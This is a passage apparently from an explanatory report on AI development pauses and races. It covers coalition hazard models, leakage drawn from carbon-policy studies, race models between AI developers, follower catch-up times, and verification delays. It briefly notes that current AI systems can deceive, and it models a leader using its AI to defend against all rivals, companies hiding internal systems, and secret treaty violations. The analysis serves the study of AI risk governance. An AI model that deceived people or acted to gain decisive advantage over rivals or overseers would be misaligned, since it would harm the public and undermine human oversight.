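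A temporary agreement can also reduce the long-run chance of catastrophe. If the eight stop for ten years while protection still has a 2% chance of being found each year, and everyone then resumes, the chance of ever suffering the catastrophe is 62% instead of 71%. If the search for protection also stops during those ten years, the chance rises to 74%, because the outsiders add ten years of danger during which protection cannot be found. In general, a temporary agreement lowers the long-run probability only if the ratio of *h* to *s* is lower during the agreement than afterwards.

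Protection also has to last. Suppose *h* and *s* are both 2%, and protection, once in place, has a 0.1% chance of failing each year. After each failure, the danger returns until someone restores the protection, so a catastrophe is certain in the long run. It would come after about 1,050 years on average, compared with 50 years with no protection at all.

### A hazard that fades

The danger may also decline gradually, without one decisive invention. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) explains that long-run survival is possible only if the hazards of all future years add up to a finite total. If a hazard starts at 2% a year and shrinks at a rate of 5% a year, the total is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, and the probability of ever suffering the catastrophe is 33%. A coalition that halves this hazard from the start lowers the total to 0.2 and the probability to 18%. That gain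 is permanent even though the coalition never eliminates the danger.

If the annual hazard falls toward zero too slowly, catastrophe is still certain eventually. For example, if the hazard after *t* years is 50% divided by *t*, it is 5% in year 10, 0.5% in year 100 and 0.05% in year 1,000. A civilization that survives to year 10 then has a 32% chance of reaching year 100, a 10% chance of reaching year 1,000 and a 3% chance of reaching year 10,000. Catastrophe is also certain if the hazard stops falling at some level above zero, perhaps because a few outsiders never adopt the safeguards.

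### Having a technology and taking the next step

Whether delay adds danger depends on where the danger comes from. A "state risk" comes from remaining in a dangerous situation. As long as countries have nuclear weapons, for example, they may use them, and the risk grows with every year of the standoff. A "step risk" comes from the transition to something new, such as the possibility that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Postponing the test for a year would not have changed that risk unless physicists used the year to improve their calculations. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

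A pause affects the two risks differently. The table assumes that nobody learns anything during the delay that makes the technology safer.

| What developers do | Risk from possession | Risk from transition |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, then continue as before | Grows by the current hazard times the length of the pause | Stops during the pause, then returns in full |
| Advance at half speed | Doubles, because each stage lasts twice as long | Stays the same if a step is equally risky at any speed |
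| Stop for good | Continues without end | Disappears |

Suppose the existing technology carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year, and the step to a stronger version carries a one-time risk of 10%, after which the danger is over. Taking the step now means a 10% chance of catastrophe. Waiting ten years and then taking the same step means a 14% chance. If research during those ten years reduces the risk of the step to 4%, the total chance falls to just under 9%. Waiting ten years lowers the total risk only if it brings the risk of the step below about 5.4%, a reduction of nearly half.

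Speed may also make each step more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the transition hazard proportional to speed raised to a power, ζ. Halving the speed doubles the time taken and multiplies the hazard by (1/2)^ζ, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(1 − ζ). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total risk. If ζ is 2, halving the speed halves the total risk, and if ζ is one half, the total rises by 41%. ζ could be above 1 if people need time to notice and correct mistakes, or below 1 if the same precaution covers many experiments at once, as when health authorities test waste water for new diseases.

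### Is standing still safe?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this distinction to challenge the idea that stopping technology is the cautious choice. If any dangerous technology already exists, stagnation leaves its risk in place forever. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly danger might be lower than today, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the following century again. Enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

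Progress can bring defences sooner, as Tabarrok also argued, and so shorten the dangerous period. It can also make societies richer, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard might therefore rise at first and later fall. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. They accept that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk by avoiding advanced experiments, but they find that the safest growth rate is still positive as long as there is any risk from possession.

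If growth stopped for a thousand years, existing dangers such as nuclear arsenals would still pose some risk. A reader of an earlier version objected in a forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that the hazard should then drop close to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers. That would be right if nearly all the risk came from transitions.

Stopping one technology can also make people rely more on another. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an online essay, gives the example of campaigns against nuclear power. Growing economies still needed electricity, so delaying nuclear plants led them to burn more coal.

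The argument for growth assumes that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together, so it is weaker against an agreement that covers a single technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show why this assumption matters with a case in which safety measures improve at a pace that doesn't depend on growth. Suppose the danger from technology grows with the square root of time, while safety measures divide it by the square of time. A hazard that starts at 10% a year then adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.2, which is an 18% chance of catastrophe. If faster growth makes the danger rise with time to the power of 1.5 and safety measures improve no faster, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is certain.

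They also note that encouraging vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may well reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. A coalition that restrains only the dangerous work could lower *h* without lowering *s*. This is harder for AI because the same systems may both create the danger and help researchers find protection against it.

### What the time would be used for

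*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models AI risk as a gap between the capability of the most advanced system and the level that safety research can handle. The hazard is zero when safety is level or ahead, and it grows with the gap when safety is behind. During a pause, the danger persists until safety research catches up with existing systems. For example, if the hazard starts at 6% a year and falls steadily to zero over four years, the risk of catastrophe during the pause is 11%. Development could then resume without risk as long as capability advanced no faster than safety.

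A pause of this kind succeeds only if safety research makes progress. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates the value of one month of delay. If a month of safety research lowers every later hazard by a fraction *m*, and *A* is the cumulative hazard still ahead, the research removes about *mA* of that hazard. The delay also adds *w*, the hazard of keeping the current system in use for another month. Delay lowers the probability of catastrophe when *mA* is greater than *w*.

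Gan applies this to a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to advance from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe during those months is 75%. At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so a month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.117 and lowers the probability to 72%. The reduction shrinks as AI advances, because waiting with a more capable system is more dangerous and less hazard remains ahead. After month 15.9, a pause with the usual amount of safety research makes catastrophe more likely. These figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

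The value of *m* may have changed in recent years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that slowing AI made little sense when people proposed it in 2023. Systems then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about those dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes current systems as an almost endless source of insight into how AI goes wrong, and believes that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He now wants companies and governments to slow the growth of capabilities without stopping development.

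By the same reasoning, it might be better to wait for even stronger systems before pausing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system with general human-level abilities but before they release it widely. They could then test the system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and finally only basic research with small gains. In many cases in his model, the best plan is to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

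In Gan's scenario, the best time to start a one-year pause depends on how productive research is at each stage and how much of it remains useful. If a month of research is equally productive at any time and its results remain useful, the pause should start immediately. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of any early knowledge no longer applies to the final systems, the best time to start is after nine months. Even then, waiting gains little, since the later pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points and an immediate one lowers it by 45. A late pause also requires developers to recognise the right moment and stop when they are closest to the reward.

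Those who expect safety research to fail may still want a very long pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would almost certainly bring doom if built with present methods, and they propose a ban without a time limit. According to Bostrom, they seem to favour building it eventually, and suggest that a team of genetically engineered people of exceptional intelligence could help to manage the transition. The website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that people need not choose between accepting the risk and giving up on progress. Its page *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* presents the ban as a way to look for a safer route to an equally good future. In terms of the formula, they believe that *s* is close to zero for current research and that only a different approach can raise it.

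### A steeper restart

A pause on building stronger AI systems may not stop chip production or the search for better algorithms. Gan assumes that available computing power doubles every six months. After a one-year pause, developers would have four times as much, and in the model their research would go twice as fast as before at the same level of capability. The unused capacity that builds up during a pause is called an overhang.

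Bostrom lists an overhang among the ways a pause could backfire. Capabilities might jump when the pause ended, and society would have lost the chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In a more extreme case, the pause might last until ordinary consumer hardware could run dangerous systems, which governments would then have little hope of controlling.

A faster restart can reduce the risk. Gan considers a one-year pause at the beginning of the scenario in which safety research achieves nothing. The pause adds only about 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, because the first systems are not very dangerous. Afterwards, developers spend less time at each of the more dangerous levels, which removes about 0.20. The probability of catastrophe falls by nearly five percentage points. If the pause starts after month 12.8, it adds more hazard than it removes.

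This result depends on ζ being 1, which makes each step equally risky at any speed. If ζ were 2, doubling the speed would double the transition risk and could cancel the benefit. An overhang is therefore a concern mainly because people may be less able to detect and correct problems when development is very fast. An agreement could limit the overhang by also covering chips and algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, but it would then have to control much more activity. The agreement could also require development to restart gradually.

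In a second set of simulations, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival that may keep advancing while the leader pauses.

### The benefits people give up

Delay has a downside even if it reduces the risk. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The surgery could kill the patient at once, but the disease will be fatal without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues the goals people intend, might prevent most of those deaths.

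Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately with a probability *x* of killing everyone would then give a life expectancy of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 for any *x* below 97%. When Bostrom allows for safety progress, some delay is often worthwhile, but usually less than ten years. The best delay is short if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and also if it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

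The answer depends heavily on whose survival counts. Binder's model compares a background hazard, *r*, with the one-time risk *P* of launching the technology. Suppose that safety research reduces *P* at a rate *k*, and that a successful launch ends the background hazard. Waiting a little longer raises the chance of a successful launch by *kP* per year, while the background hazard lowers the chance of getting that far by *r*(1 − *P*). The best moment to launch comes when the two are equal, which means

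*P* = *r*/(*k* + *r*)

Suppose *P* starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 10% a year. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, their background hazard is the ordinary death rate of about 2.5% a year, and they should launch after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 20%. But ordinary deaths do not threaten humanity's survival. If all other threats to humanity's survival add up to 0.1% a year, someone who wants to protect every future generation should wait about 39 years, until the risk is 1%.

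Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* analyses timing from the standpoint of existing people. According to a preface to the online version, Bostrom had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but left this out because the paper was already long. The paper therefore shows that delay can leave people alive now worse off, but it does not settle how long humanity as a whole should wait.

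Other dangers during a pause count against delay from either standpoint. Advanced AI might help prevent a pandemic or a war, and existing AI systems may be dangerous. Bostrom also warns that pausing too early could leave people unwilling to accept a later pause that would do more good, and that a short pause could become a permanent ban. These objections are strongest against long delays and those without a plan for ending them.

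### If the danger never ends

All the long-run gains discussed so far require the hazard to fall close to zero eventually. People who expect this often call the present a "time of perils", in which humanity can now destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent it. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that supporters of this hypothesis have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer growing wealth as one reason to believe it, but their result assumes that governments choose safety policies well.

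Thorstad's doubt also affects how much reducing the risk is worth. *Summary: High risk, low reward* outlines Thorstad's argument, which starts from a model that discounts the value of each century by the chance that humanity is already extinct. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk raises the average to five, a gain of one century. If the risk instead fell to 0.1% per century after this one, removing this century's 20% would raise the average from 800 centuries to 1,000. Removing this century's risk is therefore worth 200 times as much if the danger is temporary. People who believe that the risk will always be high have less reason to give reducing it overwhelming priority over other good causes.

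Delay still reduces the risk of catastrophe when lasting protection may be impossible, but by less. If *h* and *s are both 2% and there is a 50% chance that no lasting protection exists, the probability of ever suffering the catastrophe is 75%. Halving the hazard lowers it to 67%. If lasting protection were known to be possible, the same change would lower the probability from 50% to 33%.

Even if the catastrophe is certain to come eventually, the years before it have value. The agreement among eight of the ten developers adds 80 years to the average time before the catastrophe, which is longer than the current worldwide life expectancy at birth of about 73. It also lowers the probability of catastrophe in the next 40 years, the average remaining lifespan of people alive today, from 86% to 33%. Most people would consider that a very large benefit. Many would have time to raise children and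 grandchildren, although some later generation would still suffer the catastrophe.

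## How outsiders respond when others hold back

The agreement among eight of the ten developers cuts the hazard from 5% to 1% a year only if the two outsiders carry on as before, and they may not. Customers and engineers could leave the eight for the outsiders, who would then do more of the dangerous work. But outsiders with fewer rivals have less reason to rush, and those that copy the leaders' discoveries would have less to copy. If the agreement lasted long enough, an outsider might take the lead, and the most advanced systems would then belong to a developer that had never agreed to take precautions.

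Leakage is dangerous activity that moves to outsiders, or grows among them, because the coalition holds back. Suppose the outsiders take over 13% of the work that the eight give up. If they are as careful as the eight, this adds 13% of 4%, or about half a percentage point, to the yearly hazard. The probability of catastrophe over ten years is then 14% instead of just under 10%, still far below the 39% without an agreement. Outsiders may be less careful, though. The agreement raises the total risk if

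leakage rate × (outsiders' danger per unit of work ÷ members' danger per unit of work) > 1

The outsiders would have to be almost eight times as dangerous as the members with 13% leakage, but only slightly more than twice as dangerous with 50% leakage.

### How much carbon leaks

Economists have measured leakage in climate policy. When one country taxes carbon, its steel and cement become more expensive, and buyers may turn to imports from countries without the tax. The German Environment Agency's *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026) also describes a less visible form of leakage. If ambitious countries burn less coal, oil and gas, world fuel prices may fall, and other countries may then burn more.

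The 13% in the example comes from Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*. They found that raising the carbon price by $1 a tonne lowers emissions from cement and steel plants by 1.3% on average, and roughly calculated that trade offset about 13% of such reductions. A plant that emits a million tonnes a year would cut 13,000 tonnes, but about 1,700 of those would be emitted abroad instead. The calculation covers only trade, so leakage through cheaper fuel would add to the 13%.

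Most other studies of past policies have also found limited leakage, according to Umweltbundesamt. These findings may not hold for stricter policies, because past carbon prices were often low and governments protected exposed industries, for instance with free emission permits. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a systematic review, reports that investment moved away from the European Union's scheme and from China's pilot schemes, while the evidence on trade in goods is mixed. It also reports that forecasts of leakage are typically lower when a policy covers more of the world's emissions. A coalition therefore tends to have the largest share of its emissions cuts offset by increases elsewhere while it is small.

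How outsiders respond also depends on the choice of policy. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu) covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. Carbon taxes and emissions trading increased both the volume of imports and the carbon emitted per unit of imports. Support for clean technology did not have this effect. The Montreal Protocol likewise relied on both substitutes for CFCs and trade restrictions.

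When developers race to build a powerful technology first, the number and strength of their rivals affect how much risk they are willing to take. By contrast, a steelmaker gains sales when another country taxes carbon, but the tax gives it no new reason to be careful or careless.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

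A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win at the same safety level, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The team also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the two are equal:

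*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. It increases with *μ*, because cutting corners is less likely to change the winner when skill differs widely between teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out two cases in which teams know more. For *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Ten teams | Five teams | Two teams |
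|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 82% | 67% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 82% | 67% | 42% |

If eight of ten teams drop out and the other two know it, the risk falls by about half or more in every row. It falls because the winner takes more care. Only the winner can cause a disaster here, however many teams take part, whereas in the ten-developer example the hazard falls because fewer developers are at work. A partial agreement could therefore achieve more than its coverage suggests. But the model assumes that all teams have the same attitude to risk. If the careful teams dropped out and the reckless ones stayed, the benefit would be smaller.

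Better relations also help. With five teams, halving *e* lowers the three probabilities to 20%, 44% and 45%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

Surprisingly, disaster is more likely in the model when every team's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. If capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. For example, if *e* is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the next team, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If capabilities are private, weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful, so the outcome is dangerous only if a weak team wins. The difference is large when *μ* is high. At *μ* = 10 with two teams, the risk is about 10% if capabilities are public and 1.3% if they are private. Extra teams can lower the risk in the private case, to 0.5%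 with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

### When luck also decides the winner

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are their scores, the first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

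The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.1 ahead has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, and a 99% chance if *m* is 50. Cutting corners on safety does little to improve a state's chance of winning when luck dominates, so races with a higher *m* are usually more dangerous.

This partly reverses the earlier finding about information. When capabilities are public knowledge, a state that is far behind can see that it cannot win and has no reason to gamble, but two evenly matched states can see how close they are, and both cut corners. In an example with *μ* = 1.44 and strong enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect research to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end. Openness would then help early in a race and could become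 harmful later.

Their historical cases illustrate the effect of not knowing how far a rival has got. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In response, the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. An imagined lead can therefore speed up a rival, although this case concerns the number of weapons more than the care taken in developing them. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Germany's slow progress could not reassure the Allies because they did not know about it, so an actor that wants its restraint to calm others has to make that restraint visible.

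Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, both states take less care, because each state's own precautions secure less of the world's safety. A state that fears disaster will also choose a lower safety level against a less fearful rival than against an equally fearful one. Besides creating danger itself, a reckless outsider can therefore make a coalition's members less careful.

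A pause by the leader also changes a laggard's choices by narrowing the gap between them. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. Letting such a rival catch up is therefore dangerous. A capable laggard in a bitter rivalry may instead cut corners while it is still behind, gambling for an advantage.

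The leader could offer the laggard something in return for staying behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. Under some conditions such a pact enforces itself, because both sides would lose by ending it.

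### Does restraint persuade a rival?

Supporters of an AI race usually assume that a rival will race whatever others do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents this view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

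Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that one side's behaviour affects the other's. Suppose a rival would hold back with a probability of 20% if a country races. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.4. Holding back is worth 3 times the probability that the rival also holds back, so it is the better choice only if that probability exceeds 80%. On these payoffs, setting an example is very unlikely to be enough by itself, and the country would also need an agreement or a threat. However, the numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes. If a race carried a high risk of catastrophe, the outcome in which both countries race would be worth less than 2, and a smaller effect on the rival would be enough.

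### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan makes the pessimistic assumption that the rival races at full speed whatever the leader does. The rival, called the follower, advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If *G* is the gap, *a* the monthly progress from the follower's own research and *δ* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, then after the leader stops

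monthly reduction in the gap = *a* + *δG*

catch-up time = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the leader is 60 units of progress ahead, and the follower gains 10 units a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from diffusion. At that rate, the follower would reach the leader's present position in six months, so it is six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows. After six months, the gap is about 19 units and the follower is gaining only 4.5 units a month. It catches up about 12 months after the leader stops.

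The full simulation also lets the follower's own research speed up as its computing power grows and its AI systems improve. Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress, and a follower six months behind again needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. The 81% is not a measurement, because Gan chose the speeds of research and diffusion to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a rival with about this lag would need roughly a year. The result depends heavily on diffusion, since a follower that kept pace through its own research alone would catch up in 6 months, and one with as much computing power as the leader would do so in 4.4 months.

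A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone, which is 2 units a month in the example with constant speeds. If the leader advances at 4 units a month, its lead shrinks towards 15 units and then holds. With that lead, it could stop for only about five months before the follower caught up, so even a slowdown that preserves the lead uses up most of the time available for a later pause.

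Governments could try to lengthen the follower's catch-up time. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate of diffusion, perhaps through better security at the leading laboratories, raises it from 12 to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, perhaps by restricting its supply of chips, raises it to 13.5 months. Neither figure accounts for the cost of such measures or any retaliation.

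### A pause by one side or by both

The simulations use the same 18-month scenario as Gan's work on delay, in which the leader alone has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe at full speed. A follower racing six months behind raises the global probability to 80%.

If the leader pauses for 12 months at the start and spends the time on safety research, the global probability falls to 29%. If both sides pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. The follower's pause adds little because its systems start below the model's danger threshold, and it spends the leader's pause catching up to that level. When the leader restarts, it has more safety knowledge and more computing power, and it finishes first.

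Both figures assume lasting protection, meaning that the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes safely, for example because that country uses its AI to build a defence against everyone else's. The results change drastically without this protection, as in the last column of the table, where each country remains dangerous until it finishes its own development.

| Policy | Catastrophe if the first safe arrival ends all danger | Catastrophe if each country must finish separately |
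|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

A joint pause can last longer than 12 months because neither side overtakes the other, and the extra year of safety research lowers the risk from 27% to 7%. But if the leader's success protects only the leader, the follower resumes after the pause and goes through all the dangerous stages itself. Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's normal rate. If it grew at the leader's full rate, the risk after a 12-month pause by the leader alone would be 62% instead of 94%. If the follower kept the half rate but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. A leader that expects others to finish later therefore has good reason to publish its safety methods.

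A pause by the leader alone also looks less effective if AI develops more slowly. When Gan doubled the full-speed period to 36 months, the best such pause left a 49% chance of catastrophe, compared with 87% in a race, even assuming that the first safe arrival ended the danger everywhere.

### A safety rule that backfires

A government might prefer to let its companies advance quickly while their systems are fairly safe and slow them down only when the danger grows. Gan tested a risk ceiling, which slows development just enough to keep the monthly hazard below a limit and shifts the saved computing power to safety research. The ceiling lowers the leader's probability of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% when there is no follower, but it raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97% when a follower is racing.

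The timing of the delay causes this reversal. The hazard is highest near the end of the scenario, so that is where the ceiling holds the leader back longest. The follower keeps going and comes within 1.5 months of catching up. Two highly capable systems are then in development at the same time, and the follower has done less safety research. In the race, the leader's systems account for 67 percentage points of the global probability and the follower's for 13. Under the ceiling, the leader's share falls to 49 points and the follower's rises to 47. (The parts don't quite add up to 97 because of rounding.)

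The ceiling also delays the moment when the leader finishes and, by assumption, ends the danger for everyone. In the formula *h*/(*h* + *s*), this slows the arrival of protection while the outsider keeps adding to the hazard. The harm depends on the assumption that the leader's finishing protects everyone. If each country must finish separately, the probability is 99% with or without the ceiling. The harm also depends on the follower never slowing down. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, weaker competition makes the remaining teams more careful, but Gan's follower takes no extra precautions when the leader holds back.

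Another rule in the simulations works better because it spreads the delay over the whole period. If the leader devotes 5% of its computing power to research on stronger AI, instead of the usual 50%, and 25% to safety, the global probability falls to 41%. If it keeps research at 50% and raises safety to 25% by taking computing power from its customers, the probability is 57%. If it cuts research further, to 0.85%, and keeps safety at 25%, it barely finishes first, the period extends to 47 months, and the global probability rises to 67%, nearly all of it from the follower.

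All these percentages depend on judgements about a scenario. More generally, a rule can make a country's own systems safer but the world less safe if it delays the leader when a careless rival can catch up.

### Companies that would stop if others did

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and said "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it is very hard to enforce such an agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask what two companies with these preferences would do.

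In their model, each further advance raises a company's profits and also the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits for good. The danger comes only from advancing, and a company that stops cannot start again. For example, a company would take a step with a 6% risk of disaster if the step raised its future profits by 10% while its rival stood still. Later steps add less profit, and once a step would add only 5% at the same risk, the company prefers to stop if its rival does. If each can see immediately whether the other has stopped, both stop by that point at the latest, because the first to stop knows the other will see it and have no reason to continue.

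Matters get worse if news travels slowly or the companies distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops. If both consider this likely enough, they race until disaster strikes, even if both would have been willing to stop. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, a race that never ends is very unlikely. Faster news usually helps, but it can also tempt a company to wait until it sees its rival stop. With moderate trust, this can prevent an early stop that would have happened with slower news.

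### When profit is enough

In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the hazard depends on how far capability is ahead of safety, and companies can slow down and speed up again. The companies care only about their own profits, and no government enforces anything. They can race at full speed or advance only as fast as safety does.

Let *α* be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, two values divide the possible outcomes:

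lower limit = (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

upper limit = (1 − *g*)*α*

For example, a year of full-speed progress might raise a company's own profits by 20% and lower its rival's by 10%, while safety advances at half that speed. Each company's profits then grow by about 10% a year if both race and about 5% if both slow down to match safety.

| Hazard per year when capability is ahead of safety | What the two companies do |
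|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race |
| Between 5% and 10% | They may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | They can sustain pacing, and endless racing is no longer stable |

When the hazard is below 5%, racing adds more to profits than the hazard takes away, so a company does not gain by slowing down even if its rival firmly promises to do the same. Above 10%, a company in front gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because it gives up 10% growth to avoid a larger hazard. Between 5% and 10%, neither company gains by slowing down if its rival always races, but both are better off if both slow down. They can sustain this by each promising to race if the other does.

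Outside enforcement is least necessary when the danger to the companies themselves is large and obvious, and most necessary when the hazard is too small to deter them but still unacceptable to everyone else. A 4% yearly risk to profits might be a good gamble for investors, but a 4% yearly risk of a worldwide catastrophe adds up to about 34% over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits. Companies that also cared about harm to the public would start pacing themselves at a lower hazard.

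Faster safety research makes pacing easier because companies give up less growth by waiting for it. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. At a hazard of 6%, the companies could race forever when *g* is 0.5 but not when it is 0.8. Patience also helps if the hazard grows as capability moves further ahead of safety, because patient companies give more weight to the later, more dangerous years.

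Pacing also has to begin before capability gets too far above safety. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a company that is behind keeps racing until it draws level. If safety is close enough to capability, the leader waits for it and gives up its lead. If capability is already far above safety, waiting would take too long and expose the leader to too much danger, so it prefers to keep racing and stay ahead.

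### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

AI companies use new systems internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of an advance only months later. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a system and releasing it. If the delay is one year and safety advances at half the companies' top speed, a company that secretly races gets ahead by half a year of full-speed progress before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing too, but it never closes the gap because both have the same top speed.

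With the same profit figures and a discount rate of 15% a year, pacing at a hazard of 6% a year holds only if the delay is at most about two years. At 5.5%, the limit is about one year. Below 5%, pacing fails even with a very short delay, and at 10% or above it can hold with any delay. The limits are this long because profits in the example grow fairly slowly. If every rate were ten times as high, the limits would be a tenth as long, or about two and a half months at a hazard of 60% a year and just over one month at 55%.

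The model also assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. If internal systems could cause a catastrophe, secrecy would add danger that the rival could not see. Companies can gain from committing to reveal their internal progress, because this reassures a rival that would otherwise race as a precaution. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an independent evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, work inside the companies and track their unreleased systems.

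## Whether secret violations are found in time

A company that hides a powerful AI system will usually want to sell it eventually, which will reveal it to rivals, but a government that secretly breaks a treaty may never have a reason to disclose the violation. Suppose all ten developers promise to stop, but two continue in secret. The hazard is then 1% a year, the same as if those two had refused to sign. The other eight are worse off in one respect, because they don't know they need to respond.

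Discovering a violation helps only if there is still time to do something about it. The detection delay is the time between the start of a violation and its discovery. The response delay is the time the others then need to act effectively. They have to discover the violation within the response window:

response window = time until the violation becomes decisive − response delay

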